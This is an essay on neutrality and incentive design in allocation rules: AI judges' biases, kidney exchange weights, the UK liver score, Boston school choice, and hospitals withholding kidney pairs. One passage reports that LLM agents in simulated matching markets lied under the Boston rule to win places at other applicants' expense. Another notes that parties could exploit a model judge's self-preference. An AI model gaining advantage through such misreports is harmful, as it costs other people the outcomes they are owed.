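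Judges may prefer text from their own model family partly because it is familiar. In Awuni and colleagues' data, each word fragment of such text was about twice as predictable to them, and accounting for this reduced the measured preference by 61%. If so, Ana could gain an edge over Ben by drafting her statement with the same model that decides the case. A panel of models from several companies should dilute the effect, but it won't remove every shared error. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that mixed panels were less accurate than they would have been if their members' mistakes had been independent.

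The identity of the parties now seems to matter less than many people expect, at least when a name is the only clue. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of fictitious job applications that differed only in having a typically Black or typically white name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, advanced white names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the 3.01-point gap, treated the two applications differently in 15% of its pairs, but most of these differences cancelled out in the total. Vohra and Ravikiran also found no clear effect of race in any of 36 planned comparisons, though hiring was the only setting where they could rule out a small penalty in rankings.

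Bias towards status is a bigger problem than demographic bias. Basu and Chakraborty tested eleven models on decisions in ten fields, such as lending and insurance. Changing names or other demographic details altered 2.2% of decisions, less than the roughly 5% that changed with trivial rewording. Changing the prestige of a source or credential altered 5.8% of decisions overall and 22.6% in finance. For example, a model might recommend buying a share if the analyst worked at a famous bank, but not if the same analysis came from a blog. Lukassen and colleagues also found that AI judges from 2026 react as strongly as older ones to citations and to an emotional tone. A party's language can count against it too. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites several studies in which models gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data.

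### Two objections

One objection is that no rule is neutral in its effects. Buterin agrees that "neutrality is never total", since paying everyone the same for mining a block favours people with cheap electricity. A referee that counts only signed documents would rule the same way if the parties' names were swapped, but it would still favour landlords, who tend to keep their paperwork.

Even so, some rules are much more neutral than others. A tenant who learns that only signed documents count can start collecting signatures, but she can do little about a referee that rules against her because of her name. A landlords' association could still pick the signed-documents rule because it knows that landlords are the ones who have the documents. The choice of which features count therefore needs its own justification, as it does when a kidney exchange gives some patients priority. So does the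 choice of who decides, since a rule can treat every name alike and still let token holders vote on how their own bets are settled.

The other objection is that a neutral procedure can preserve an unequal starting point. If Ana and Ben want the painting equally but Ana has $100 to spend and Ben has $60, a second-price auction will sell it to Ana every time. Exchanging their names would not change the result, because the bidder with more money wins.

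The designers of a rule can correct for this openly. A school allocator that gives priority to children from poor families still passes the swap test, because any child with the same family income gets the same priority. An operator can also help outside the rule, for example by paying for an interpreter for a party who cannot afford one. Either is better than having the referee quietly favour the poorer party, because the other side can see the correction and argue against it.

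Buterin also warns against rejecting every remedy that is not perfectly neutral. A blockchain that pays all its miners the same and all its developers nothing treats the members of each group equally, but it leaves the developers' work unfunded. Where no neutral solution exists yet, he would accept a less neutral one with safeguards, such as payments that phase out unless people renew them. But neutrality does not require anyone to make such corrections, so an operator that is happy with the starting point can run a strictly neutral procedure and leave the starting point unchanged.

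## Value judgments inside an allocation rule: kidney exchange

Many patients with failed kidneys have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but has an incompatible blood or tissue type. A kidney exchange collects these patient-donor pairs and looks for swaps. If Ana's donor can give to Ben and Ben's donor can give to Ana, both patients can have a transplant. Each donor gives a kidney only if their own patient receives one.

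In the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, among other countries, a fixed optimising algorithm picks the kidney swaps. It does not use names or learn from data. Any moral judgment in the result comes from what the operator set it to maximise.

### Choosing the swaps

The operator starts with a compatibility graph, which has a point for each pair and an arrow from one pair to another if the first pair's donor can give to the second pair's patient. Type O donors can give to anyone, and type AB patients can receive from anyone. Otherwise, the donor and patient must have the same blood type. Antibodies rule out some of these matches.

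A loop of arrows is a cycle, in which each patient gets a kidney from the donor in the previous pair. Exchanges usually limit cycles to two, three or four pairs because all the operations must happen at once, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. A chain starts with an altruist who gives a kidney to a stranger. The stranger's donor then gives to the next patient, and so on.

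Each possible transplant has a weight, and the weight w of a cycle or chain is the sum of the weights of its transplants. Let x be 1 if a cycle or chain goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm solves an integer program to find the values of x that maximise the sum of w·x over all possible cycles and chains. Each pair can take part in at most one chosen cycle or chain, since a donor has only one kidney to spare. If every weight is 1, the program maximises the number of transplants.

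A committee often sets the weights. Freedman and colleagues report that the American exchange's weights have depended on which hospital registered the pair and on whether the patient had once donated an organ, among many other factors.

Suppose Cara has type A blood and a type B donor, while Ana and Ben both have type B blood and type A donors. Cara can swap with Ana or Ben, but not both. With all weights at 1, the program maximises 2x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ is the swap with Ana, x₂ is the swap with Ben, and x₁ + x₂ can be at most 1. The maximum is two transplants with either swap, so Cara gets a kidney and either Ana or Ben goes without.

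Nothing in the program favours one of them over the other, so the choice depends on details of the software. If the software favoured the pair listed higher in the file, Ana could win because her hospital registered her a day earlier, though nobody had decided that this should count. A coin toss would at least be neutral, but an operator who wants something better has to say which facts about Ana and Ben matter.

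### A survey to break ties

Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 ordinary people online to each name four facts about patients that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not. Participants named age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, but the instructions had used age as an example, which probably raised its total. The corresponding counts were 53 and 5 for habits such as diet and drug use, 44 and 9 for general health, and 18 and 5 for having dependants.

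Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Every participant judged all 28 possible pairs of the eight resulting profiles. Participants chose the profile of the 30-year-old light drinker without cancer in 94.0% of its comparisons, and that of the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4%. They penalized heavy drinking more than cancer. They also chose the 70-year-old light drinker without cancer (56.1%) more often than the 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer (43.5%).

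The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their games. If two profiles have scores p and q, the model predicts that a participant will prefer the first with probability p/(p + q). The top profile has a score of 1 and the next has 0.236, so the model predicts that about 81% of people will prefer the top one. The paper points out that this doesn't mean saving the top patient is four times as important as saving the next.

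For that reason the scores only break ties. The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants with every weight at 1. It then solves the problem again using the survey scores, without letting the number of transplants fall. In a tie between Ana, a 30-year-old light drinker with cancer in remission (0.236), and Ben, a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily (0.103), Ana gets the kidney every time.

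In simulations of five years of daily matching, the exchange found a match for about 61.7% of pairs with or without the scores. Each profile's match rate was about 62% without the scores, but with them the top profile's rate was nearly twice the bottom one's. Ties are evidently so common that the rule for breaking them often determines who gets a match.

The researchers got almost the same matches when they replaced the survey scores with evenly spaced ones, from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order. Only the order can affect a choice between two patients, such as Ana and Ben, but the sizes of the scores can matter when two equally large matchings differ by several patients. For example, the best and worst profiles together beat the second and third under the survey scores (1.003 to 0.339) but narrowly lose under the evenly spaced ones (1.993 to 1.997). Such reversals had little effect overall,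 which is useful for an operator because a group of people can agree on an order more easily than on numbers.

Nearly all of the effect was on pairs with a type O patient or a type AB donor. Type O patients can take only type O kidneys, which are scarce in an exchange because most type O donors can give directly to their own patient. Type AB donors can give only to type AB patients. Other pairs were matched at similarly high rates under both versions. In a large pool, Ana and Ben would probably both get a kidney eventually, regardless of Ben's past drinking. A heavy drinker with type O blood might not, but the survey didn't include blood type.

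### People who disagree

With a single set of scores, the choice of an 81% majority always wins. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) aims to give minority views some influence. Its method uses the same 289 people's answers to estimate how widely views differ on age, drinking and cancer. Whenever a new pair joins the pool, the algorithm draws one view at random from that spread, rather than using the donor's own, and weights the patients the pair's donor could give to accordingly. The algorithm still puts the number of transplants ahead of these weights.

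Freedman measured how each recipient ranked, from 1 (highest) to 8, in the view drawn for that donation. The median rank over 50 simulated runs was 3.24 with drawn views, 3.66 with the single set of scores and 4.06 with no scores. This is weaker evidence for using drawn views than it looks, because that method was optimising for the same views used to measure the results, so it was likely to come out ahead.

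Patients with unpopular profiles get more kidneys this way than with the single set of scores, under which patients with the top profile almost always got a match. But Ben could now miss out on a kidney because the exchange randomly drew a view that counts heavily against drinkers, while someone just like him gets one the next day. The process is neutral, since the outcome depends only on the three agreed facts and chance, but it is hard to explain to Ben. An operator who wants heavy drinkers to have some chance could instead run a lottery with published odds.

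### Counting transplants

Both papers put the number of transplants above anything the participants said. Freedman calls matching as many pairs as possible "obviously morally preferable", all else being equal. Often all else is not equal, and then maximising transplants is also a value judgment.

Freedman and colleagues give a case with four pairs. Suppose Cara now has type AB blood and a type O donor whose kidney she can't take because of antibodies. In a three-transplant exchange, Cara's donor gives to Ben (type O), Ben's type A donor gives to Dan (type A), and Dan's type AB donor gives to Cara. In a two-transplant exchange, Cara's donor gives to Ana (type O), and Ana's type AB donor gives to Cara. Cara gets a kidney either way, so the choice is between helping Ana and helping both Ben and Dan, and the algorithm always picks Ben and Dan.

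Suppose Ana is 30, healthy and a light drinker, while Ben and Dan are both 70, with a history of heavy drinking and skin cancer in remission. Most people in the survey would put Ana ahead of either man. Suppose also that a transplant would add 25 years to Ana's life and 6 years to each of theirs. Treating the two men instead of Ana would mean two transplants rather than one, but 12 added years of life rather than 25.

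The survey can't settle this, because no respondent had to choose between one patient and two. Treating its scores as amounts of value would be absurd, since one patient with the top profile would then outweigh more than 300 with the bottom one. Freedman and colleagues were right not to use them that way. But an exchange still has to choose which patients receive kidneys, and if it leaves the scores out of that choice, it favors whichever option gives more patients a transplant.

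There is a good case for headcount. It requires no forecast of how long anyone will live, and patients don't have to argue that their lives are worth more than other people's. Someone who didn't know which patient they would be would also have a reason to favour it, because more transplants mean a better chance on average. That reason is less convincing to Ana, who knows that she has type O blood and an AB donor, and that pairs like hers are the hardest to fit into a large matching. The count also leaves out hospitals that respond by keeping their easiest pairs out of the exchange. The operator can still defend headcount, but should announce it as a moral choice and make that defence to people like Ana.

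### The British liver score

Britain's scheme for allocating livers from deceased donors forecasts how long patients will live. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the health service considered three goals. Giving livers to the sickest patients means fewer deaths on the waiting list, but some of those patients won't survive long afterwards. Giving them to whoever would live longest with a transplant gets the most years of use from each liver, but more of the sickest patients die waiting. The scheme adopted the third goal as a compromise, giving each liver to the patient whose life it would extend the most.

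The UK's current scheme for allocating livers from deceased donors began in March 2018. Before then, livers went to hospitals by region and then to patients by need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Now most adults on the national list get a Transplant Benefit Score for each liver that becomes available. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, defines the score as the patient's estimated five-year survival with that liver minus their estimated five-year survival on the list. The estimates come from statistical models fitted to past patients' records, so the score is a learned policy that stays fixed until somebody updates it.

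The trouble came from the five-year limit, because the score ignores everything after the fifth year. Suppose Ana is 30 and Ben is 65. With the liver, each can expect to live about 4.5 of the next five years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that this is typical of most groups of patients. Without the liver, Ana can expect 2.5 years and Ben six months. The score is the difference, which is 2 years for Ana and 4 for Ben, so Ben gets the liver. But if the transplant would let Ana live another 30 years and Ben another 12, she would gain 27.5 years and he would gain 11.5.

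The developers set the cap at five years because they lacked data for longer periods. Narayanan and colleagues argue that the cap defeats much of the scheme's purpose. Since nearly everyone's predicted survival with a transplant is about the same, the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without one. A patient group warned in 2015, three years before the launch, that the cap would understate the benefit to younger people.

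Younger patients had always waited longer for a liver. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* gives an average wait of 172 days for 26- to 39-year-olds before the scheme, about 40 more than for people over 60. Under the scheme the gap grew to 156 days. Narayanan and colleagues cite a Financial Times quote from a liver specialist in Birmingham, who said that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were.

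The scheme's defenders reply that it prevents deaths, and Narayanan and colleagues accept that follow-up studies found it saved more lives than the old system. The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Any gain may also be partly due to sharing livers nationally, which began at the same time as the score.

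The score also disadvantaged patients with liver cancer. It predicted that they would live longer without a transplant than otherwise identical patients without cancer, and in its first three years they rarely received a liver. The developers had fitted separate models to the two groups, so the error wasn't visible in either model alone. They revised the estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 they removed whether a patient was in hospital from the score. Neither change removed the disadvantage to young patients.

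A formal review followed in 2025. In *NLOS*, PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease that often appears in early adulthood, endorsed the draft recommendations, which included a simpler score based on need, no use of unadjusted age, a public calculator and a way to appeal. The charity also complained that changes agreed earlier had not been implemented after more than five years. At the end of the year, Manas (2025) told transplant staff in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and would move to implementation.

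Removing age from the formula would be easier to explain than to justify. Narayanan and colleagues think the main fault is what the score predicts, and that people who check an algorithm for bias focus too much on its inputs. They would rather collect data over a longer period, or constrain the score so that recipients' ages roughly match what society thinks is right. The constraint would work only if someone had the authority to say what that is.

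### Who sets the weights

The public has a strong claim to a say in these value judgments, since it supplies the organs and anyone may need one. Freedman objects that a committee excludes most of the people an exchange serves. Surveys are also cheap to run. The participants who compared all 28 pairs of patients got a dollar each. But they were not a representative sample, and nobody told them the prognosis for a patient whose skin cancer is in remission. The results for heavy drinkers also suggest that a majority can be hard on a minority whom it blames for their own illness.

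Clinicians know what a transplant is likely to do for a given patient, and they already have most of the influence over allocation. In Britain, liver doctors monitor the scheme and senior staff at NHS Blood and Transplant make the final decisions. Medical training is less help with other questions, and Freedman and colleagues doubt that it makes anyone a better judge of whether having small children should affect a patient's priority. Doctors also see some patients more than others. Nigel Heaton, a liver surgeon, told the BBC he wanted the system adjusted for his younger patients because they had done nothing to cause their disease.

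Patients have the best record of finding mistakes. A patient group gave the warning in 2015. Officials kept telling Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old who needed a liver, that she wouldn't understand the score, but she used a web calculator built by a surgeon's team to see how much her age counted against her. Patients also compete for the same organs, however. PSC Support wants extra points for disadvantaged groups such as its own members, and those points would move other patients down the list.

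Pressure from patients and doctors can change an allocation rule, at least for groups that attract sympathy. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children in Britain waited five times longer than adults for a heart, partly because adults came first for any heart from a donor aged 16 or over. On December 2, 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority for those hearts from the following week. The change may well be right, but a 50-year-old with few supporters is unlikely to get a rule changed this way.

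The developer has the weakest claim to choose but often does so anyway, as with the five-year cap. Freedman and colleagues say that AI researchers should help set weights because they can work out the consequences. This ability is a good reason for them to simulate each proposed rule and publish who would gain and lose, but it doesn't give them the authority to decide which losses are acceptable.

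No group should set the weights alone. A publicly accountable body should choose the goal and the facts that count, and clinicians should supply the forecasts. Patients should be able to try their own details in the formula before it takes effect. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) asks for part of this, including peer review of the liver calculation and its publication in a form that patients can understand. Narayanan and colleagues want a broader public debate about the ethics behind all such schemes, not only consultation on each one. They cite *Voices in the Code*, a book about the design of an American kidney algorithm, as evidence that public participation can uncover flaws the developers missed. They also acknowledge that the design process took ten years, during which a far worse system stayed in use.

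## Resistance to false reports: school choice and hospitals

An allocator with well-chosen goals can still fail if the people reporting to it have a reason to mislead it. To give families the schools they like, a city has to ask them which schools those are, and to maximise transplants, a kidney exchange has to rely on hospitals to enter their patients. School assignment and kidney exchange both usually run on fixed algorithms, so economists can work out when a false report would benefit whoever makes it and sometimes change the rule to remove that benefit.

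### Two rules for three seats

Suppose schools A, B and C have one seat each. Students 1 and 2 both prefer A, then B, then C. Student 3 prefers B, then A, then C. When too many students want a school, it admits them in a priority order that the city sets, based on things like whether a child lives nearby or has a sibling there. School A's order is 1, 2, 3 and school B's is 2, 3, 1. Nobody competes for C, so its order doesn't matter.

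Until 2005, Boston assigned students to schools by the Boston rule, also called immediate acceptance. Each school first considers only the students who listed it first and permanently admits as many as it has room for, in priority order. The schools then fill any remaining seats from second choices, and so on. If all three students are honest, A takes student 1 and turns away student 2, while B takes student 3. B is then full, so student 2 ends up at C, although she is at the top of B's priority order. If she had falsely listed B first, B would have taken her ahead of student 3.

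Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962, makes every acceptance provisional. Students apply to their first choice, and each school holds the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, which compares them with those it already holds. In the example, A holds student 1 and rejects student 2. Student 2 applies to B, which drops student 3 to make room for her. Student 3 applies to A, which keeps student 1, and then goes to C. No one is left to apply, so the provisional places become final.

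| Rule and reports | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston rule, everyone honest | A | C | B |
| Boston rule, student 2 lists B first | A | B | C |
| Deferred acceptance, everyone honest | A | B | C |

Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for students, mainly because applying to a favourite school first doesn't hurt a student's chances at the others. After A turns her away, student 2 has the same claim to B as if she had applied there first. A full proof also has to rule out lies that help a student by changing whom the schools turn away. Mathematicians and economists provided one in the early 1980s. The guarantee holds only if families can list enough schools. If the city let each family name only one, student 2 would have to give up on A and name B.

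The children end up in the same schools in the last two rows of the table, but the number who get their stated first choice differs. It is two out of three when student 2 lies under the Boston rule, and only one when everyone is honest under deferred acceptance. A city that judged its allocator by this number would therefore prefer the Boston rule, which gives families a reason to lie.

### Why Boston changed its rule

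In Boston's main entry grades, between 77% and 86% of children got their stated first choice. After a 2003 newspaper story about flaws in the city's school assignment rule, the school district met a group of economists who wanted to replace it, and asked them for proof that families were gaming it. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, report what they found in the records for 2001–02.

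At the Lyndon, a popular elementary school, 151 families listed it first and only 45 listed it second. Listing it second was pointless because families who listed it first filled all the places. The economists asked officials whether every nearby family put the Lyndon first. The officials said obviously not, since nobody could get in without priority. They had been sceptical that parents gamed the rule, but their answer described parents doing so. The district's own guide advised parents who wanted a better chance at their first choice to "consider choosing less popular schools".

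Other families had not worked this out. In one kindergarten grade, 202 children got none of the schools on their lists. The economists could test 159 of these cases, and found that 64% of those children would have got a listed school if their parents had deleted the oversubscribed schools from the top of their lists. Deleting only the first school was usually enough. The test changes one list at a time, so it doesn't show that all these children could have got in together.

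Fairness to these families became one of the most persuasive arguments for a change. The superintendent, Thomas Payzant, told the school committee that a strategy-proof rule "levels the playing field" for parents who strategise badly or not at all. Officials also wanted families to list schools honestly, because they were thinking of redrawing the school zones and couldn't tell which schools families really liked. The committee voted unanimously for deferred acceptance in July 2005. It chose this rule over top trading cycles, another strategy-proof rule, which in effect lets children trade their priorities. Payzant thought that children should not be able to trade a priority based on a sibling, and that the trading would be harder to explain to parents.

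### Sincere and sophisticated families

Pathak and Sönmez (2008) prove a formal version of the fairness argument in *Leveling the Playing Field*. They divide families into sincere ones, who always list schools in their true order, and sophisticated ones, who choose the list that gets them the best result given everyone else's lists.

Suppose instead that student 3 also prefers A, then B, then C. She is last in line for A, so if she is sophisticated she lists B first and gets it. If student 2 is sincere, she lists A first, is rejected, finds B full and goes to C, even though she had higher priority at B than student 3 and wanted it just as much. Pathak and Sönmez prove that, in general, the Boston rule gives the results that a stable rule such as deferred acceptance could give if the city moved sophisticated students ahead of every sincere student who had not listed the school first. In the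 equilibrium that is best for them, sophisticated students do at least as well as under deferred acceptance.

This may explain why the leader of a group of about 180 well-informed Boston parents asked the city to keep the algorithm and give parents more information. The survey *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) reports that experiments and real school systems have consistently shown the same widespread strategising, often at the expense of less informed families.

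Sincere students don't always lose under the Boston rule. In the original example, student 3 honestly prefers B and gets it, but only because student 2 is honest too. The theorem also assumes a strict priority order at every school, whereas Boston put students into a few broad categories and used a lottery to order students within each one. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) shows that in large random markets with such coarse priorities, many students prefer the Boston rule and many prefer deferred acceptance, among both the sincere and the sophisticated.

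Coarse priorities also allow a better defence of the Boston rule. In 2011 the economists Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Yeon-Koo Che and Yosuke Yasuda argued that the rule lets families show how much they want a school. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara all prefer school A to B and B to C, and only a lottery separates them. A is worth 10 to each of them and C is worth 0, but B is worth 2 to Ana and Ben and 8 to Cara. Under deferred acceptance they submit identical lists and each has a one-in-three chance of each school, so Ana and Ben each expect 4 and Cara expects 6. Under the Boston rule, Cara can list B first and be sure of getting it, which gives her 8. Ana and Ben then each have an even chance of A or C, which is worth 5 on average, so all three do better than under deferred acceptance.

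But Cara has to guess correctly what the others will do. If Ana also lists B first, Cara gets it only half the time and expects 4, less than she would get under deferred acceptance. Boston's records suggest that many parents would guess badly. The Boston rule also may not give families schools higher on their lists than deferred acceptance does. According to *Asymptotic Equivalence of Immediate and Deferred Acceptance* (2026), as the number of students grows, the average position of the school a student gets worsens at the same rate under both rules, even when every family reports truthfully.

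### Two impossibility theorems

Deferred acceptance is consistent with the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which rules out strategy-proof voting in most cases. The theorem assumes that the rule uses no randomness and that voters may rank the outcomes in any order. In the three-school example, the outcomes are the six ways of placing three students in three schools. Deferred acceptance assumes that student 2 cares only about her own seat, so if she goes to B, she doesn't mind which of the others goes to A. This assumption excludes most of the rankings that the theorem needs. It also means the guarantee doesn't cover a family that cares where their child's best friend goes.

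A rule can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by using randomness. A city could choose among three sites for a library by drawing one voter's ballot at random and following it, and nobody would have a reason to lie. In a second-price auction, every bidder would rather pay less, which again limits the possible rankings. The theorem still applies to a more capable AI, because it covers every rule that turns reports into outcomes without randomness, including one computed by a neural network.

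The economist Alvin Roth proved a second limit in 1982. It applies when both sides of a market report their preferences, as when hospitals hire new doctors. A matching is stable if no doctor and hospital would both rather have each other than what they got. Roth showed that no rule that always produces a stable matching can be strategy-proof for both sides, if each side may rank the other in any order and refuse anyone.

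Suppose Ana and Ben are new doctors, and the North and South hospitals have one job each. Ana prefers North and Ben prefers South, but North prefers Ben and South prefers Ana. Giving both doctors their first choice is stable, and so is giving both hospitals theirs. If the rule favours the doctors, North can claim it would rather leave the job empty than hire Ana. The only stable matching then sends Ben to North and Ana to South, so North gets the doctor it wanted. If the rule favours the hospitals, Ana can gain in the same way by claiming she would refuse any job but North's, so somebody can gain by lying whichever stable matching the rule picks.

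Boston could ignore this limit because the city set its schools' priorities and the schools had no preferences of their own. In New York, as Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues point out, high schools were active players, so the limit does apply. It is even stricter for schools with several seats, because no stable rule is strategy-proof for them, even if students' incentives are ignored. An operator facing strategic people on both sides therefore has to decide which side should be able to tell the truth safely.

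### People who lie when honesty is best

Many people misreport their preferences even when honesty is their best strategy. Before 2014, psychology applicants in Israel went through a mostly decentralised admissions process. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer replaced it with a central match that was stable and strategy-proof for applicants, as they describe in *Redesigning the Israeli Psychology Master's Match* (2017). Applicants could rank the same programme with and without funding. *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, a later paper by the same three researchers, reports that applicants often said they preferred a programme without funding to the same programme with it.

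This can lose an applicant a scholarship but cannot improve their chance of admission. Perhaps some applicants thought that asking for less would make them more attractive. A 2020 post on a market-design blog, *incentive compatibility is not enough*, suggests that they were confused, and adds that researchers have since found similar behaviour in other markets. But not all false reports are mistakes. A student who is certain to miss school A loses nothing by leaving it off the list, and one who hates rejection may prefer not to hope for it.

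The economist Shengwu Li proposed rules that make it easier for people to see that honesty is in their interest. A rule is obviously strategy-proof if, whenever someone has to act, the worst result they could get by continuing honestly is at least as good as the best they could get by departing from honesty. Letting students take turns choosing a school meets this test, because a student who picks her favourite of the remaining schools gets it, and any other pick gets her one she likes less.

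Deferred acceptance fails the test. In the original example, an honest list could leave student 3 at C, while a false list with A at the top could get her A if the other two happened to want different schools. Honesty is still best, because whenever the false list would get her A, the honest one would get her A or B. But she has to reason through the cases to see this, and Li's test is meant for people who don't reason that way.

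Cities can't easily switch to an obviously strategy-proof rule, because in general no rule can be both stable and obviously strategy-proof for applicants, as Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015) show in *Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof*. One exception is when all schools share one priority order, since students can then choose in that order. *Classification of Priorities Such That Deferred Acceptance is Obviously Strategyproof* (2020) sets out which priorities allow a rule with both properties. A city that favours children who live near each school has a different order at each one, so it will usually have to explain deferred acceptance instead.

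One way to explain it is from a single family's point of view. The priorities and the other families' lists determine which schools a child could get, and the rule assigns the child to whichever of those is highest on the child's own list. If Student 2 could get B or C, she gets the one she lists higher. Boston concentrated on practical advice. Payzant wanted the district to tell parents not to strategise, but to visit schools and talk to teachers instead of estimating how many siblings would apply. Economists have begun to test such explanations in experiments, as in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024).

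### Language models as applicants

Families may soon have an AI do this reasoning for them. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had language models apply for places in simulated markets with five applicants and five places. They gave each model its own preferences, everyone else's, and the matching rule. They used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran each setting 100 times.

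The models were better than people at recognizing when honesty was their best strategy. Under deferred acceptance, they reported truthfully 95% of the time on average, compared with about 55% for people in an earlier experiment with the same preferences. When applicants chose in a random order, the models were honest 99% to 100% of the time, compared with 40% to 60% for people in other experiments. Under the Boston rule, which can reward lying, the models lied often, and their lies tended to get them better places at other applicants' expense.

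They still made mistakes when the rule was complicated. Gemini was typically honest only 70% to 90% of the time under top trading cycles, even though that rule is strategy-proof. Across all the rules, the models were honest 62% of the time when the places were at schools and 58% when they were jobs, though the underlying problem was the same. Some models named the rule and its best strategy without being told either, presumably because their training data described them. A city that publishes a clear explanation of its rule may therefore improve the advice that families get from chatbots.

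These markets were tiny, every participant had full information, and the models were given their preferences. An AI advising a real family would have to find out what the family wants and guess what thousands of others will do. Pathak and Sönmez's model suggests that if only some families had good advice under the Boston rule, the rest would lose their priority to them. It also suggests that if all families had good advice and priorities were strict, no family would do better than it would by reporting honestly under deferred acceptance. Replacing the Boston rule with deferred acceptance gives families the same benefit without making them depend on an adviser.

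### Hospitals that keep their easy pairs

A hospital can mislead a kidney exchange by not entering some of its patient-donor pairs, even if it says nothing false about any patient. Suppose there are seven pairs, numbered 1 to 7, and each can swap only with the pairs numbered just before and after it. East hospital has pairs 1, 4, 5 and 6, and West has 2, 3 and 7. The exchange can arrange at most three swaps, which give kidneys to six patients and leave out one pair, either 1, 3, 5 or 7.

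If the exchange would leave out one of East's pairs, East can hold back 5 and 6 and swap them itself. To maximise transplants, the exchange then matches 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, so all four of East's patients get kidneys. If the exchange would leave out one of West's pairs, West can swap 2 and 3 itself. The exchange then matches 4 with 5 and 6 with 7, so all of West's patients get kidneys. No rule that always maximises transplants can therefore make it safe for both hospitals to enter all their pairs. If both hold pairs back, the exchange receives only 1, 4 and 7, which cannot swap with each other, and the total falls from six transplants to four.

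In *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (2019), Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues studied how often this happens in the United States, where hospitals may choose which pairs to enter. The most useful pairs offer a scarce type O kidney and have a patient with another blood type. In a simple model with only types O and A, each such pair adds two transplants to a large exchange, because its donor can give to a type O patient whose own type A donor gives to the pair's patient. A pair with a type O patient and a type A donor adds nothing, because the exchange already has more such pairs than it can match.

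If a hospital has two of the useful pairs and they can swap with each other, it can do the swap itself and get kidneys for two of its patients. If it enters both pairs instead, each has an 80% chance of a match, so it expects only 1.6 transplants for its patients. A hospital that cares only about its own patients will keep the pairs, even though entering them would add four transplants across all hospitals in the simple model, and just under three by Agarwal and colleagues' more realistic estimate.

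Their records from 2008 to 2014 suggest that many hospitals kept such pairs. About 62% of exchange transplants took place within a single hospital, outside the three big national exchanges. In those transplants, 22.8% of type O donors gave to non-O patients, compared with 6.5% at the National Kidney Registry, the largest exchange. Giving an O kidney to a non-O patient can be justified when antibodies make the patient hard to match. Such patients accounted for about half of these cases at the registry but almost none within hospitals.

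Agarwal and colleagues estimate that fixing the problem would add between 240 and 500 transplants a year, or 30% to 63% of the total at the time. Poor rewards for sharing pairs explain only part of the loss. Many hospitals didn't use the registry at all, though nearly all of them probably had patients they could not match themselves. Joining brings fees, extra tests and paperwork. A hospital receives perhaps $100,000 to $160,000 for a transplant, while the full benefit, mostly to the patient and the insurer, is about $1.1 million. These costs can therefore deter a hospital even when they are trivial compared with the full benefit.

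### Points and mandates

The people who run kidney exchanges have known for years that hospitals may reserve easy pairs for their own swaps and leave the national pool with the hard ones. OPTN's *KPD Priority Points*, a paper from the American organ-transplant network, cites a 2012 conference that noted the problem. One response was to let hospitals use the national exchange without giving up their internal matches. In the network's pilot programme, the algorithm gave 75 extra points to a match within one hospital, and the network considered giving more. Sandholm, Gentry and colleagues (2013) reran 15 past rounds of matching with different bonuses. The largest, 9,999,999 points, forced the algorithm to choose matches within a hospital. A big enough bonus should reassure hospitals that they can keep their internal matches, but it also makes the exchange repeat the swaps that waste O kidneys.

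Agarwal and colleagues would instead reward a hospital for how many transplants its pairs make possible. It would earn points for each pair it shares and spend one point whenever a patient of its own got a kidney. They estimate that a useful pair without serious antibody problems adds 1.34 transplants. The hospital with two such pairs would therefore earn 2.68 points on average and spend 1.6. The remaining 1.08 points would be enough for about one more transplant for a hard-to-match patient. The hospital could expect about 2.7 transplants by sharing its pairs, compared with two by keeping them.

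A points system creates its own opportunities for false reports. If hospitals earned points for entering a pair, they could enter pairs just to collect points. The proposal therefore awards points only when a transplant happens, and raises the award to allow for pairs that never find a match. The operator also has to decide how many points a hospital may owe and how often to recalculate the point values.

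Exchanges have tried simpler rewards. When a hospital brings in an altruistic donor, most exchanges give a transplant to one of its patients who has no donor. After 2014 the National Kidney Registry began rewarding hospitals for easy-to-match pairs as well. Its *2020 Q4 NKR Quarterly Report* (2021) lists the top "Center Liquidity Contributors" and the match offers that resulted from this measure. As far as Agarwal and colleagues knew, the registry's system was not based on how many transplants each pair adds. They estimate that better rewards alone would recover only about 55 to 120 transplants a year, so they also recommend subsidies for taking part.

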